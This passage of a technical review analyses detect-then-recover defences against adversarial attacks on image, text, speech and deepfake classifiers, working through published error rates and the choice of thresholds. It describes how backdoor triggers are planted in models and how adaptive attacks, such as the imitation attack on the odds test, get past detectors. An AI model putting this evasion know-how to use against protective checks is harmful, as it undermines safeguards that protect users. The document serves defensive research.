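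Its strongest rival here is Object Seeker, a certifiable defence whose guarantee depends on assumptions about the patch. It cuts the image in two along many lines, runs the model on the pieces, and merges the results. Some cuts should leave the hidden object on a side without the patch.

Object Seeker had a higher recovery rate than Saliuitl in seven of eight tests. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, Object Seeker recovered 64.8% of single-patch attacks and lost 0.6% of clean predictions, while Saliuitl recovered 54.0% and lost 2.9%. On INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, Object Seeker recovered 65.2% of single-patch attacks and Saliuitl 59.1%, but only 66 attacks succeeded, so the gap is four images.

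These rates seem to check only whether each original object still has a matching box, so extra boxes don't affect them. Victorica and colleagues found that Object Seeker produced many duplicate boxes and many boxes where there was no object. A car that detects a pedestrian who isn't there may make an emergency stop.

Mean average precision penalizes extra boxes. With scores scaled so that the undefended model gets 1 on clean images, Saliuitl scored 0.51 on attacked VOC images and 0.995 on clean ones, while Object Seeker scored 0.46 and 0.96. However, Victorica and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each measure, so Object Seeker's 64.8% recovery and its clean score of 0.96 may come from different configurations.

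### Separating the detector from the inpainting

The appendix to *Saliuitl* (2025) includes a version with ideal inpainting, which replaces the covered pixels with those of the original clean image. This is impossible in practice, but it shows how much a better inpainting method could help. On ImageNet with one patch, recovery rose from 88.7% to 93.3%, and lost predictions fell from 0.71% to 0.01%.

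The drop in lost predictions follows from the test's design, because putting a clean image's own pixels back leaves it unchanged. The recovery figure is more informative. When false alarms do no harm, the best threshold is one that flags every image, and Victorica and colleagues appear to have chosen the best threshold for each version. If so, the detector missed no attacks here, and the remaining failures, just under 7%, must come from covering the wrong area or stopping too early.

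The 4.6-point gap between real and ideal inpainting therefore has two possible causes. Real inpainting is imperfect, and it also forces the builder to choose a stricter threshold, which misses some attacks. The published figures don't show how much each contributes.

Other versions kept the recovery step and changed the detector. A support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, gave 87.2% recovery and 1.28% lost predictions on clean images. The original neural network, given only the number of marked locations as input, gave 88.1% and 1.29%. Both changes nearly doubled the clean-image losses, which were still small. This is decent evidence that a good recovery step can tolerate a weaker detector, although the thresholds differed and the appendix doesn't list the false positive rates behind these figures.

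Inpainting quality mattered little for clean images. Filling the covered area with plain black raised lost predictions only from 0.71% to 0.93%. PAD also paints suspicious areas black, but it has no separate detector and treats every image. Most of Saliuitl's advantage over PAD on clean images therefore probably comes from the gate, the choice of area and the rule that keeps the original label, rather than from more realistic filling.

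Object detection is harder. On INRIA with one patch, even ideal inpainting recovered only 63.6% of attacks, so a better inpainting method could add less than five percentage points. With two patches, ideal inpainting raised recovery from 38.7% to 72.6%, so a better method would be worth the effort there.

### What to expect from one fixed threshold

All of Saliuitl's recovery rates above are best cases, because Victorica and colleagues tried every detection threshold from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and reported the best result for each attack scenario. They also tuned the rival defences, so those benefited too. But a deployer has to choose one threshold without knowing the number or shape of the patches in the next attack.

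| Patches on ImageNet | Recovery rate | Lost prediction rate |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 88.7% | 0.7% |
| Two squares | 85.4% | 0.6% |
| Four squares | 84.4% | 0.9% |
| One triangle | 50.7% | 6.1% |

For square patches, the rates of lost clean predictions are close and the losses come from mostly the same images, so the best thresholds were probably similar. With one fixed threshold, a deployer would probably recover from somewhat over 80% of these attacks while losing about 1% of clean predictions.

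The high lost prediction rate for triangles may partly reflect the sample, because the rate covers only clean images whose attacked versions fooled the classifier. For triangles, that was 9% of the images, and those images may be unusually fragile. But if the threshold chosen for squares is stricter than the one used for the triangle result, it will recover at most half of the triangular attacks.

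It is safer to set the threshold on separate clean images, at a loss the deployer can accept, and then test every attack at that threshold. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for a robot defence in *Detect and Suppress*. They used separate data to choose a threshold with a false positive rate below 2%, then measured false positive rates of 0.39% and 0.71% in the main tests.

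Victorica and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows Saliuitl's detector. The attacker designs a patch both to hide an object and to lower the detection score, and a weight γ balances the two aims. (The published formula adds the score instead of subtracting it, which would reward patches that get detected, but this is presumably a misprint.) The team made five patches for each of seven values of γ and tested them on INRIA.

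As γ rose, the detector caught fewer patches and recovery fell, but the patches also hid fewer objects. This supports the claim that this attack struggled to fool the model and the detector together. It doesn't establish the broader conclusion Victorica and colleagues draw, that Saliuitl is robust to adaptive attacks, because the attacker never targeted the recovery loop, for instance by making it reach the half-picture limit before it covers the patch, and the test didn't include image classification.

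### Making the treatment narrower

The robot defence from Horiba and colleagues illustrates the effect of a harsh recovery step. It protects models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The recovery step suppresses one internal feature that responds to patches. The table shows how often two such models completed their tasks with no attack.

| Model | No defence | Suppression always on | Suppression behind a detector |
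|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54.4% | 35.2% | 54.6% |
| SmolVLA | 41.4% | 19.0% | 36.6% |

The detector prevents nearly all of the damage to π0.5, but SmolVLA still loses 4.8 points. With 500 attempts per figure, some of that loss could be due to chance. Robot tasks are especially likely to trigger false alarms because the detector runs at every step. If f were 0.5% per step and the errors were independent, a 300-step task would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. The recovery step therefore needs to be mild enough for the robot to continue the task after a false alarm.

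Applying a recovery step to fewer layers of a model can spare clean inputs. *PASA-KV* (2026) describes Guard, a defence that protects selected layers of a robot-control model. Applying Guard to all 30 layers cut success on clean inputs from 93.5% to 53.0%. Clean success stayed at 93.5% when Guard covered only five chosen layers, and success under attack was 87.5%, compared with 49.7% for the full version and 1.3% for no defence. The attacks were fixed patches that didn't adapt to Guard, so an attacker who knew which layers were unprotected might do better.

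### Checking a repair before accepting it

A builder can also add a check that rejects a repair if it looks harmful. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one in another defence for robots. The system tries several edits on each suspicious region, such as different ways of removing its detail, and measures how the attention of the robot's model shifts. An edit qualifies only if it draws attention away from the region and a different kind of edit leaves the model's attention to the rest of the scene much the same. The best candidate must then pass a further check. If no edit qualifies, the system leaves the image unchanged.

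This guard doesn't need a clean copy of the image, which wouldn't exist in real use. But it checks only whether the edits agree, not whether they are correct. Two edits could both erase a cup that the robot has to pick up and still agree about the rest of the table.

A stronger check is possible when the repair applies to a whole model. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) look for backdoors, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. A backdoored model behaves normally until a picture contains a trigger, such as a small pattern, and then gives the attacker's chosen label. Their method looks for the label the attacker probably chose, reconstructs a trigger for it, and trains a small add-on to make the model ignore that trigger.

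Arazzi and Nocera tested a detector that triggers repair on 48 clean models, and it raised false alarms on 12 of them, or 25%. The rate was 41.7% for models with ten labels and 8.3% for those with more. The unnecessary repairs lowered clean accuracy by only 2.7 points on average and 4.7 at worst. Two other repair methods, applied to clean models without a detector, lowered it by 20 to 31 points on average.

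The largest drop in clean accuracy stayed under five points because the method keeps only versions of the model whose clean accuracy is within five points of the original. This limit may make the method less effective at removing backdoors. After repair, triggers still worked 19.9% of the time on average, compared with 8.3% and 12.7% for the two harsher methods.

This result has limited implications for a pipeline that repairs inputs. An auditor repairs a model once and can test it on labelled clean images before accepting the change, but a pipeline repairs one image at a time without the correct label, so it can't measure accuracy before returning a prediction. The auditor's accuracy loss averages about 0.7 points over all 48 clean models, but it falls entirely on the 12 repaired models and lasts as long as they are in use. In a pipeline, a false alarm affects only the image that triggered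 it.

A pipeline builder can still apply the same rule before deployment by collecting clean images that the detector flags, running them through each candidate recovery step, and rejecting any step that lowers accuracy on them by more than five percentage points. With a false positive rate of 5%, this would limit the expected accuracy loss across all clean inputs to 0.25 percentage points, provided the system receives similar images in use.

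## Pipelines in which one test both detects and corrects

Some defences apply the recovery step to every input, classify the result, and raise an alarm if the new answer differs from the classifier's answer for the original input. In the simplest version, accuracy can be calculated without the detector's two error rates.

### Voting on rewritten copies

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, describe a system of this kind for text, called RS&V. Attackers often fool text classifiers by replacing several words with synonyms, chosen so that their combined effect changes the label. RS&V makes further replacements at random, which tends to break up the combination:

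1. It makes 25 copies of the text. In each copy it picks 60% of the words at random (80% for long film reviews) and swaps them for synonyms, leaving very common words such as "the" alone.
2. The classifier gives every copy a score for each possible label.
3. RS&V adds up the scores over all the copies. The label with the highest total is the voted label. A few confident copies can therefore outweigh a larger number of uncertain ones.
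4. If the voted label differs from the classifier's label for the original text, RS&V raises an alarm and outputs the voted label. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label.

The two outputs in step 4 are the same, because RS&V keeps the classifier's label only when the vote agrees with it. The table lists the cases.

| Input | Vote agrees with the classifier | Vote disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, classifier right | No alarm, right answer | False alarm, wrong answer |
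| Clean, classifier wrong | No alarm, wrong answer | False alarm, right answer if the vote is right |
| Successful attack | Missed attack, wrong answer | Caught attack, right answer if the vote is right |

In every cell the output is the voted label. If the vote is right on a share v₁ of clean texts and v₂ of attacked ones, end-to-end accuracy is just

E = (1 − q)v₁ + qv₂

and neither f nor m appears. A missed attack costs nothing extra, since flagging it would have produced the same wrong label. A false alarm can cost a right answer, but v₁ already includes that loss. A perfect detector in front of the vote could only restore the classifier's own accuracy on clean texts.

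The table shows results for BERT, a language model from Google, against TextFooler, a synonym attack.

| Data | Clean, no defence | Clean, RS&V | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (4 topics) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 61.3% | 92.5% |
| IMDB film reviews (2 labels) | 91.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% | 89.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers (10 topics) | 76.7% | 75.8% | 17.9% | 71.6% |

On clean text, a perfect detector would raise accuracy by 0.3 points for AG's News and 0.9 for Yahoo, but lower it by 0.2 for IMDB, where false alarms corrected slightly more mistakes than they caused. The design's main drawback is the time it takes, because the classifier has to label 25 extra copies of every text, attacked or not.

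### Requiring a margin

Detection errors matter again if the system overrules the classifier only when the vote disagrees with it by a clear margin. Suppose a two-label classifier labels 1,000 clean reviews correctly and mislabels another 1,000 that an attacker has altered. The invented figures below show the results of the vote.

| Vote | Clean reviews | Attacked reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the classifier | 970 | 80 |
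| Disagrees narrowly | 25 | 60 |
| Disagrees clearly | 5 | 860 |

Without a margin, the system classifies 97.0% of clean reviews and 92.0% of attacked reviews correctly. With a margin that ignores narrow disagreements, it classifies 99.5% of clean reviews and 86.0% of attacked reviews correctly. Accuracy on attacked reviews falls because the system now misses 60 attacks that the vote had corrected.

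The margin raises accuracy if attacks make up less than 25/85 of the inputs, or about 29%. When 1% of inputs are attacks, accuracy is 99.4% with the margin and 99.0% with no defence. The defence without the margin, in which detection errors don't matter, has the lowest accuracy, at 97.0%.

### A separately trained detector

*The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2023) presents RAPID, a defence for text whose detector doesn't depend on the repair. Yang and Li train one network both to classify texts and to recognise attacks, using examples from BAE, PWWS and TextFooler. If the detector flags a text, RAPID attacks it again with PWWS to push it away from its current label, much as Morimoto and colleagues' rectifier does with images. It makes three repaired versions and uses the label of the one most similar to the other two.

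This detector can miss an attack that the repair would have fixed. The table gives results for BERT. "Attacked" accuracy covers the whole test set, using the original text wherever the attack failed. The last column is newly calculated and shows the highest accuracy possible if only detected attacks are sent to repair.

| Data and attack | Clean | Attacked | Attacks detected | After repair, as published | Highest possible with the detector |
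|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, PWWS | 94.3% | 32.1% | 90.1% | 92.4% | 88.1% |
| AG's News, BAE | 94.3% | 74.8% | 57.6% | 93.6% | 86.0% |
| Yahoo, TextFooler | 76.5% | 13.6% | 87.5% | 70.5% | 68.6% |
| SST2 film reviews, BAE | 91.7% | 35.2% | 79.0% | 89.8% | 79.8% |
| Amazon reviews, PWWS | 94.2% | 15.6% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 92.1% |

The published accuracy is above the limit in every row. For example, BAE lowered accuracy on AG's News from 94.3% to 74.8%, so the attack succeeded on 19.5% of all texts. The detector caught 57.6% of those, or 11.2% of all texts, so repair could raise accuracy to 86.0% at most. The published 93.6% would be consistent with a test that assumed perfect detection and repaired every successful attack, even if the detector had missed it.

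The clean column has a similar problem, because its figures match those in a separate table for classifiers trained without the detector. Joint training changed clean accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points, and the false positive rate was about 2%, so the complete system's accuracy on clean text could be up to 2.4 points lower than the column's figures.

Yang and Li also re-ran RS&V and got much worse results than its designers, though some of the new figures are hard to believe. With only two labels, RS&V detects a successful attack exactly when the vote restores the right label, so the detection and repair rates should be equal. For PWWS on Amazon reviews, however, the table lists 29.6% detected and 45.3% repaired. Counting repairs only among detected attacks would not explain the difference, because that rate would have to be 100%.

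A trained detector can also fail on attacks that are new to it. RAPID detected only 60% to 65% of attacks from CLARE, which was not in its training data, and accuracy after repair was 52% to 65%. RS&V avoids this weakness because it has no detector to train, but it depends entirely on the vote for both detection and correction.

### The odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use random noise to detect and correct attacks on images. They found that adding noise to an attacked image tends to raise the score of the right label relative to the wrong one, though usually not by enough to restore the right label. Their test measures this shift in scores.

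Let y be the classifier's label for an image x, let z be some other label, and let s be the classifier's scores before it turns them into probabilities. For random noise η, the shift towards z is

g(z) = [s_z(x + η) − s_y(x + η)] − [s_z(x) − s_y(x)]

The system averages this over many noisy copies. It then subtracts the average shift for clean images with label y and divides by the standard deviation, because some pairs of labels are naturally easier to confuse. If the result for any z reaches a threshold, the system flags the image. In the basic version, it then outputs the label whose result exceeds its threshold by the most.

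Suppose an attacked stop sign scores 9.0 for "120 km/h" and 7.0 for "stop". With noise, the scores average 8.2 and 7.7, so the gap shrinks by 1.5, from 2.0 to 0.5. If the average shift for clean "120 km/h" signs is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standardized shift is (1.5 − 0.3)/0.3 = 4. A test with a threshold of 2.5 would flag the image and change its label to "stop". Adding up the scores, as RS&V does, would keep the wrong label, because "120 km/h" still has the higher average.

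The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for three classifiers and PGD attacks of up to 8/255. The corrected labels come from a second version, in which a small trained classifier predicts the new label from the shifts.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Attacks detected | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attacked accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.2%, 96.0% | 2.6%, 92.7% |
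| Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 93.8%, 93.6% | 3.9%, 89.5% |
| Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 73.5%, 71.0% | 14.5%, 67.6% |

The threshold works like the margin in the voting example. In the basic version, a false alarm on a correctly labelled image always produces a wrong answer, as with the re-attack rectifier. The trained version seems to behave the same way. In another test, the wide residual network had a false positive rate of 4.5%, and its clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Clean accuracy shouldn't fall by more than the false positive rate, so the four-layer network's 2.5-point drop and 1.4% false positive rate probably come from different runs or thresholds.

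### Attacks that imitate normal scores

Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that averages its gradients over 100 noisy copies, so that the perturbation keeps working under noise. Detection for the wide residual network fell to 71.4% and corrected accuracy to 56.0%. They concluded that even an attacker who knows about the defence can't evade the detector.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) showed that this was wrong. An attacker only has to make the wrong label as robust to noise as a normal label, not as robust as possible. The attack first records the average scores of clean images in the target class, with and without noise. It then adjusts the perturbation until the attacked image's scores are close to both averages.

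They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a different network but the same 8/255 limit. With a moderate amount of noise and a 5% false positive rate, the odds test caught 99.9% of ordinary attacks, 48.8% of attacks averaged over noisy copies and 2.2% of the imitations. At the other noise levels they tried, it caught less than 1% of the imitations. The test therefore flagged imitations less often than clean images, and flagging 5% of images at random would have caught more of them.

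Correction fails along with detection. On average, the right label was not the most likely one for these images at any noise level, and the shift towards it had disappeared. Since the odds test corrects only what it flags, it could restore at most 2.2% of the labels. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that other researchers also defeated the test, using PGD with a custom objective.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector that caught 62.7% of the imitations. An attack that also targeted this detector cut its detection rate to 1.7%. They tested one noise level at a time, while the original system combines several by majority vote, but voting seems unlikely to have stopped the attack.

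### Comparing outputs before and after purification

The same idea works with any purification method. The system runs the model on the original and purified inputs, and flags the input if the output changes a lot. Zuo and Zeng (2021), in *Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, erase random pixels and fill them in with a standard inpainting method. They tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. After the treatment, the classifier still labelled 90.5% to 96.6% of them correctly, depending on how many pixels were erased. The success rate of attacks fell from 100% to between 3.1% and 7.1%.

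Using the restored label every time would therefore lose 3.4% to 9.5% of the right answers on clean images. Zuo and Zeng instead train a second classifier to detect attacks from the outputs for the original image and 11 restored copies. The better version of this detector had a false positive rate of 0.9% for the same type of network and caught over 99% of attacks. A pipeline that used restored labels only for flagged images would lose the right answer on at most 0.9% of clean images.

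Two studies from July 2026 apply the method to speech and to deepfakes. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, protect systems that decide whether two recordings have the same speaker. Such a system computes a similarity score, and its equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where it accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. Their purifier, PnP, is a network that learns what noise to add to a recording. The detector raises an alarm when purification changes the similarity score by more than a threshold, which is set on clean recordings to give a false positive rate of 1%.

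| Purifier | Attacks detected | EER on attacked speech after purification |
|---|---|---|
| PnP, main version | 96.60% | 3.55% |
| SpeechTokenizer (compresses and rebuilds speech) | 95.95% | 8.65% |
| Ordinary random noise | 94.55% | 3.35% |
| PnP, simpler version | 93.40% | 6.15% |

Without purification, the EER on these attacks was 75.75%. SpeechTokenizer shows that good detection doesn't guarantee good recovery, because a change in the score can trigger the alarm even if the new score is wrong. Purifying every recording with the main version of PnP raised the EER on clean speech from 1.25% to 1.75%. Purifying only the recordings that trigger the alarm could avoid most of that increase, but Bai and colleagues tested detection and purification separately and never ran the combined system.

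*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* uses a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 × 3 block around it. It compared six deepfake detectors built on the same image model. For one of them, EFFORT, the change in output after filtering separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the type of fake. The other five ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. JPEG compression at a quality of 70 or below made even EFFORT's signal unusable.

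The study also found that one detector's raw score shifted by an average of 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones. When the researchers converted the scores to probabilities and back, the shift of 31 shrank to 0.30, because the probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 for the computer to store the difference. An alarm of this kind should therefore use raw scores. The researchers used the filter only to flag images and didn't try to recover the right labels.

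### Why misses and failed recoveries coincide

If a perturbation survives purification, the model still gives the purified input the wrong label, and its output may hardly change. In that case the system raises no alarm, but an alarm wouldn't have helped, because the same purification has already failed to correct the input. Missed attacks therefore tend to be ones that recovery can't fix. Recovery can also fail on detected attacks, since purification can change one wrong label to another, which sets off the alarm without restoring the correct label.

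This affects what a builder can conclude from separate error rates. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 1,000 successful attacks, and recovery would fail on 150 if applied to all 1,000. The table compares the case where these failures are independent with the case where recovery would also fail on every attack the detector misses.

| Outcome | Independent failures | Coinciding failures |
|---|---|---|
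| Caught, recovery works | 765 | 850 |
| Caught, recovery fails | 135 | 50 |
| Missed, recovery would have worked | 85 | 0 |
| Missed, recovery would have failed | 15 | 100 |
| Accuracy on these attacks | 76.5% | 85.0% |

Multiplying the detection and purification success rates, 90% and 85%, gives 76.5%, which is 8.5 points too low if the failures coincide. With a perfect detector, the combined rate would be 85% in both columns. That would be a worthwhile improvement if the failures are independent, but no improvement if they coincide, because only better purification can help then.

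Measuring recovery only on caught attacks can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. When the failures coincide, recovery works on 850 of the 900 caught attacks, or 94.4%. Someone might then expect a perfect detector to give 94.4% accuracy, but it would still give 85%.

Real systems probably fall between the two columns. A successful attack on RS&V escapes the alarm only if the vote is wrong, so a missed detection always coincides with a failed correction. A margin or a threshold weakens this link, since the output can shift enough to restore the label but not enough to set off the alarm. Roth and colleagues quote figures that fit this pattern for feature squeezing, an older before-and-after test. It detected 100% of one attack, with a corrected accuracy of 83%, but the figures against PGD were 55% and 56%. If every missed attack gives a wrong answer and the EER can stand in for the failure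 rate, PnP's error rate on attacked speech would be about 6.8% with independent failures and about 3.6% with coinciding ones.

At fixed error rates, the defender does better when detection and correction fail on the same inputs. But this lets an attacker defeat both with one perturbation, as the imitation attack did to the odds test. A separate detector such as RAPID's at least gives the attacker a second obstacle. The two parts can also treat the input differently, as in DGAP, which uses a light purification for detection.

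An attacker can use the alarm to cause errors. When Bai and colleagues attacked the simpler version of PnP with full knowledge of it, the EER was 53.3% with the purifier and 1.2% on the same recordings without it. The original scores were nearly always right, and purification made many of them wrong. Such a large change should set off an alarm that compares scores before and after purification, and a gated pipeline would then replace a right answer with the purifier's wrong one.

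## Setting the threshold and the strength of treatment

The best threshold for a detector depends on how common attacks are, how much treatment helps attacked inputs and how much it harms clean ones. A builder can also vary the strength of treatment with the detector's score, instead of applying it fully or not at all.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose the detector gives an input the score s. Let p₁(s) be the frequency of that score among attacked inputs and p₀(s) its frequency among clean ones. Sending every input with this score to recovery gains r − u correct answers per attacked input and loses a − b per clean one. Accuracy therefore rises if

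q · p₁(s) · (r − u) > (1 − q) · p₀(s) · (a − b)

Rearranging gives the threshold rule:

p₁(s) / p₀(s) > (1 − q)(a − b) / [q(r − u)]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common the score is among attacks than among clean inputs. In the invented example from earlier, q = 0.01, a − b = 0.10 and r − u = 0.75, so the right side is 0.099/0.0075, or about 13.

An input that only just meets this condition is still probably clean. The odds against an attack are 99 to 1 before the detector runs, and a likelihood ratio of 13 reduces them to about 7.5 to 1, or a 12% chance of an attack. Recovery is still worth the risk because it adds 0.75 correct answers per attacked input and loses only 0.10 per clean one.

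The next table applies the rule to an invented detector whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for clean inputs and 3 for attacked ones. The last two columns give the accuracy lost compared with a perfect detector.

| Attack share | Likelihood ratio needed | False positive rate | Miss rate | Points lost | Points lost with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
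| 0.1% | 133 | 0.09% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 13 | 0.9% | 26% | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 5.9% | 7.5% | 1.10 | 7.50 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 20% | 1.5% | 1.58 | 37.50 |

When one input in a thousand is an attack, the threshold that gives the highest end-to-end accuracy misses more than half of the attacks, because catching more of them would make more answers wrong on clean inputs than it would correct on attacked ones.

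Builders don't have to estimate the two frequencies separately, because the likelihood ratio at a given threshold equals the slope of the ROC curve at that point. In the example, the best point is where the slope is 13. It is even easier to count the correct answers at each threshold, using the log of test inputs described earlier. Counting also accounts for the way a, b, r and u may differ for inputs near the threshold.

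### The link to refusing uncertain inputs

The rule is closely related to an older one for classifiers that may refuse to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way to trade errors against refusals. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, in his model, the classifier refuses whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for refusing. A gated pipeline replaces that penalty with the expected loss after recovery.

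A pipeline can combine the two. Let p be the probability that an input is an attack, given its score. In the invented example, the expected error is 0.05 + 0.90p if the classifier answers directly and 0.15 + 0.05p if the input goes through recovery first. If a refusal counts as 0.16 of a wrong answer, the system should answer directly when p is below about 12%, use recovery between 12% and 20%, and refuse above 20%. If a refusal counts as more than 0.20 of a wrong answer, refusing is never the best choice.

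All of this assumes the probabilities are accurate. When they contain errors, a single threshold may no longer be optimal, and a separate threshold for each label can do better.

### When the attack share is unknown

A builder who can't estimate q can choose a threshold at which it doesn't matter. The accuracy lost to detector errors is the same for every q if

f(a − b) = m(r − u)

For the invented detector, that means flagging about 16% of clean inputs and missing about 2% of attacks. The loss is then 1.6 points whatever the attack share q, and no other threshold has a smaller worst-case loss. But when attacks are rare, this threshold loses more accuracy than having no recovery at all, which would lose only 0.75 points at an attack share of 1%.

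A rough upper limit on q is usually more useful. If the builder is confident that attacks will stay below 5% of inputs, setting the threshold for 5% minimizes this detector's worst-case loss, at 0.77 points. If the true share is 1%, the loss at that threshold is 0.44 points instead of the best possible 0.29.

An attacker may also need only one success, such as getting one forged document accepted, in which case average accuracy is the wrong thing to optimise. Ten independent attempts have a 95% chance of getting at least one attack past a detector with a 26% miss rate, and a 20% chance if the miss rate is 2.2%. One way to allow for this is to multiply r − u by the relative harm of a successful attack. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the required likelihood ratio in the main example falls from 13 to 1.3.

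The builder can instead set the false positive rate to the highest level that users with clean inputs will tolerate, then catch as many attacks as possible at that rate. This doesn't require a value for q. A threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the lowest possible miss rate for any chosen false positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Radar engineers similarly adjust a receiver's threshold to keep the false alarm rate constant as the background noise changes.

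### Why most flagged inputs can be clean

A false positive rate that sounds low can still produce far more false alarms than real ones. Shen, Bi and colleagues, in *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, presented a detector called Falcon at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They tested it on image-recognition services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. By their summary, it catches about 80% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose that one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, Falcon would then produce these results:

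| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 80 | 20 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,075 flagged inputs, 98.4% are clean. Catching more attacks would barely change this, because 98.0% of flagged inputs would still be clean even if the detector caught all 100 attacks. Falcon's false positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, and VoteAlign's rate on CLIP is below that.

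An attacked input is 16 times as likely as a clean one to trigger Falcon's alarm (80% divided by 5%). With the recovery step from the invented example, if 1% of inputs were attacks, this ratio would need to exceed 13 for recovery to improve accuracy, so sending flagged inputs to recovery would raise accuracy slightly. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the ratio would need to exceed 133, so the pipeline would be more accurate if it ignored the alarm.

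The detection rate and the false positive rate are both uncertain. Across four attacks on the six services, the detector caught between 78% and 96% of adversarial images, depending on the attack and service, so the summary figure of 80% is cautious. The false positive rate of 5% comes from only 100 clean images, five of which raised an alarm. If those images are the only evidence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. That range is too wide to show whether the alarm is worth acting on when 1% of inputs are attacks.

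### How Falcon works

Falcon is meant for a third party that can see a service's labels and confidence scores but not the model behind them. It needs only two queries per image. Like the before-and-after tests in the previous section, it alters the image and checks how much the output changes, but it does so with noise fitted to each image.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a football. As they added more noise, the label of the attacked version changed at an intensity of 0.1, while the clean version kept its label up to 2.4. Any intensity between those limits separates the two. Ordinary random noise often fails to do this because it also disturbs the parts of a clean picture that the classifier relies on. Falcon chooses its noise as follows:

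1. One network compresses the image and another rebuilds it. Both have trained only on clean images, so they preserve the main structure and lose fine detail, including part of any perturbation. The difference between the original and the rebuilt image becomes the noise pattern.
2. A third network reads the pattern and chooses its intensity, σ. Its training minimises 1/σ + 0.1 × (the distance between the original and noisy images). The first term favours strong noise, which disrupts attacks, and the second favours weak noise, which spares clean images.
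3. Falcon adds the pattern to the image at that intensity and queries the service again. The detection score is 1 − c, where c is the cosine similarity between the two sets of confidence scores, plus 1 if the label has changed.

For example, if the label stays the same and the similarity is 0.98, the score is 0.02. If the label changes and the similarity falls to 0.30, the score is 1.70. The threshold is 0.5, so any change of label raises an alarm.

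Falcon has no recovery step, so the service rejects flagged images as invalid. Shen and colleagues warn against using the rebuilt image from the first step as a repair, because a rebuilt adversarial image may still contain enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier, and a rebuilt clean image may have lost details that the classifier needs.

The share of attacks a detector catches also depends on its training images. At the same 5% false positive rate, Falcon caught 94% of attacks on ImageNet photographs after training on similar photographs. After training on small CIFAR-10 pictures, it caught 6% of attacks on a face-recognition model, barely more than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

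### Falcon against an attacker who knows it

Shen and colleagues also tested Falcon against attackers with full knowledge of it. These tests used the researchers' own ImageNet classifier instead of the commercial services. The table shows attacks that try to fool the classifier and avoid detection at the same time. In the "few labels" columns, Falcon had trained on images from only ten of the classifier's 1,000 classes, which is closer to its situation with a commercial service. DSA is a recent attack designed for such services.

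| Attack | All labels, attacker unaware | All labels, attacker aware | Few labels, attacker unaware | Few labels, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 90.0% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| PGD | 93.1% | 60.5% | 82.3% | 52.9% |
| C&W | 94.0% | 63.8% | 82.0% | 51.7% |

According to the abstract, Falcon can maintain its accuracy against an attacker with complete knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-point drop for PGD and C&W, though Falcon still caught half of these attacks, a much better rate than several older detectors achieved. In the same study, MagNet caught about 1% of attacks by another method designed to evade detectors.

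With a catch rate of 52%, an alarm is only about ten times as likely for an attacked input as for a clean one. The invented example requires a ratio of at least 13, so the same threshold that was barely worth using against unaware attackers would now lower accuracy.

Loosening the threshold would make this worse. For the attack that MagNet nearly always missed, Falcon seems to catch about 52% at a 5% false positive rate and 68% at a 10% rate. The looser setting therefore flags an extra 16% of attacks and an extra 5% of clean images. These additional inputs have a likelihood ratio of only about 3, compared with nearly 7 for all flagged inputs. A builder has to judge a threshold change by the additional inputs it flags, because the average overstates how likely they are to be attacks.

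### Choosing among several strengths

Recovery steps often have adjustable strength. Strong treatment removes more of the perturbation, but it also removes more of the original input. If b(t) and r(t) are the accuracies on clean and attacked inputs after treatment of strength t, the best strength is the one that maximises

(1 − p) · b(t) + p · r(t)

where p is again the probability of an attack given the score. The simple threshold rule covers the case with only two strengths, none and full. The table adds an invented light treatment to the running example.

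| Treatment | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on attacked inputs | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | Below 4.3% |
| Light | 93% | 50% | 4.3% to 21% |
| Strong | 85% | 80% | Above 21% |

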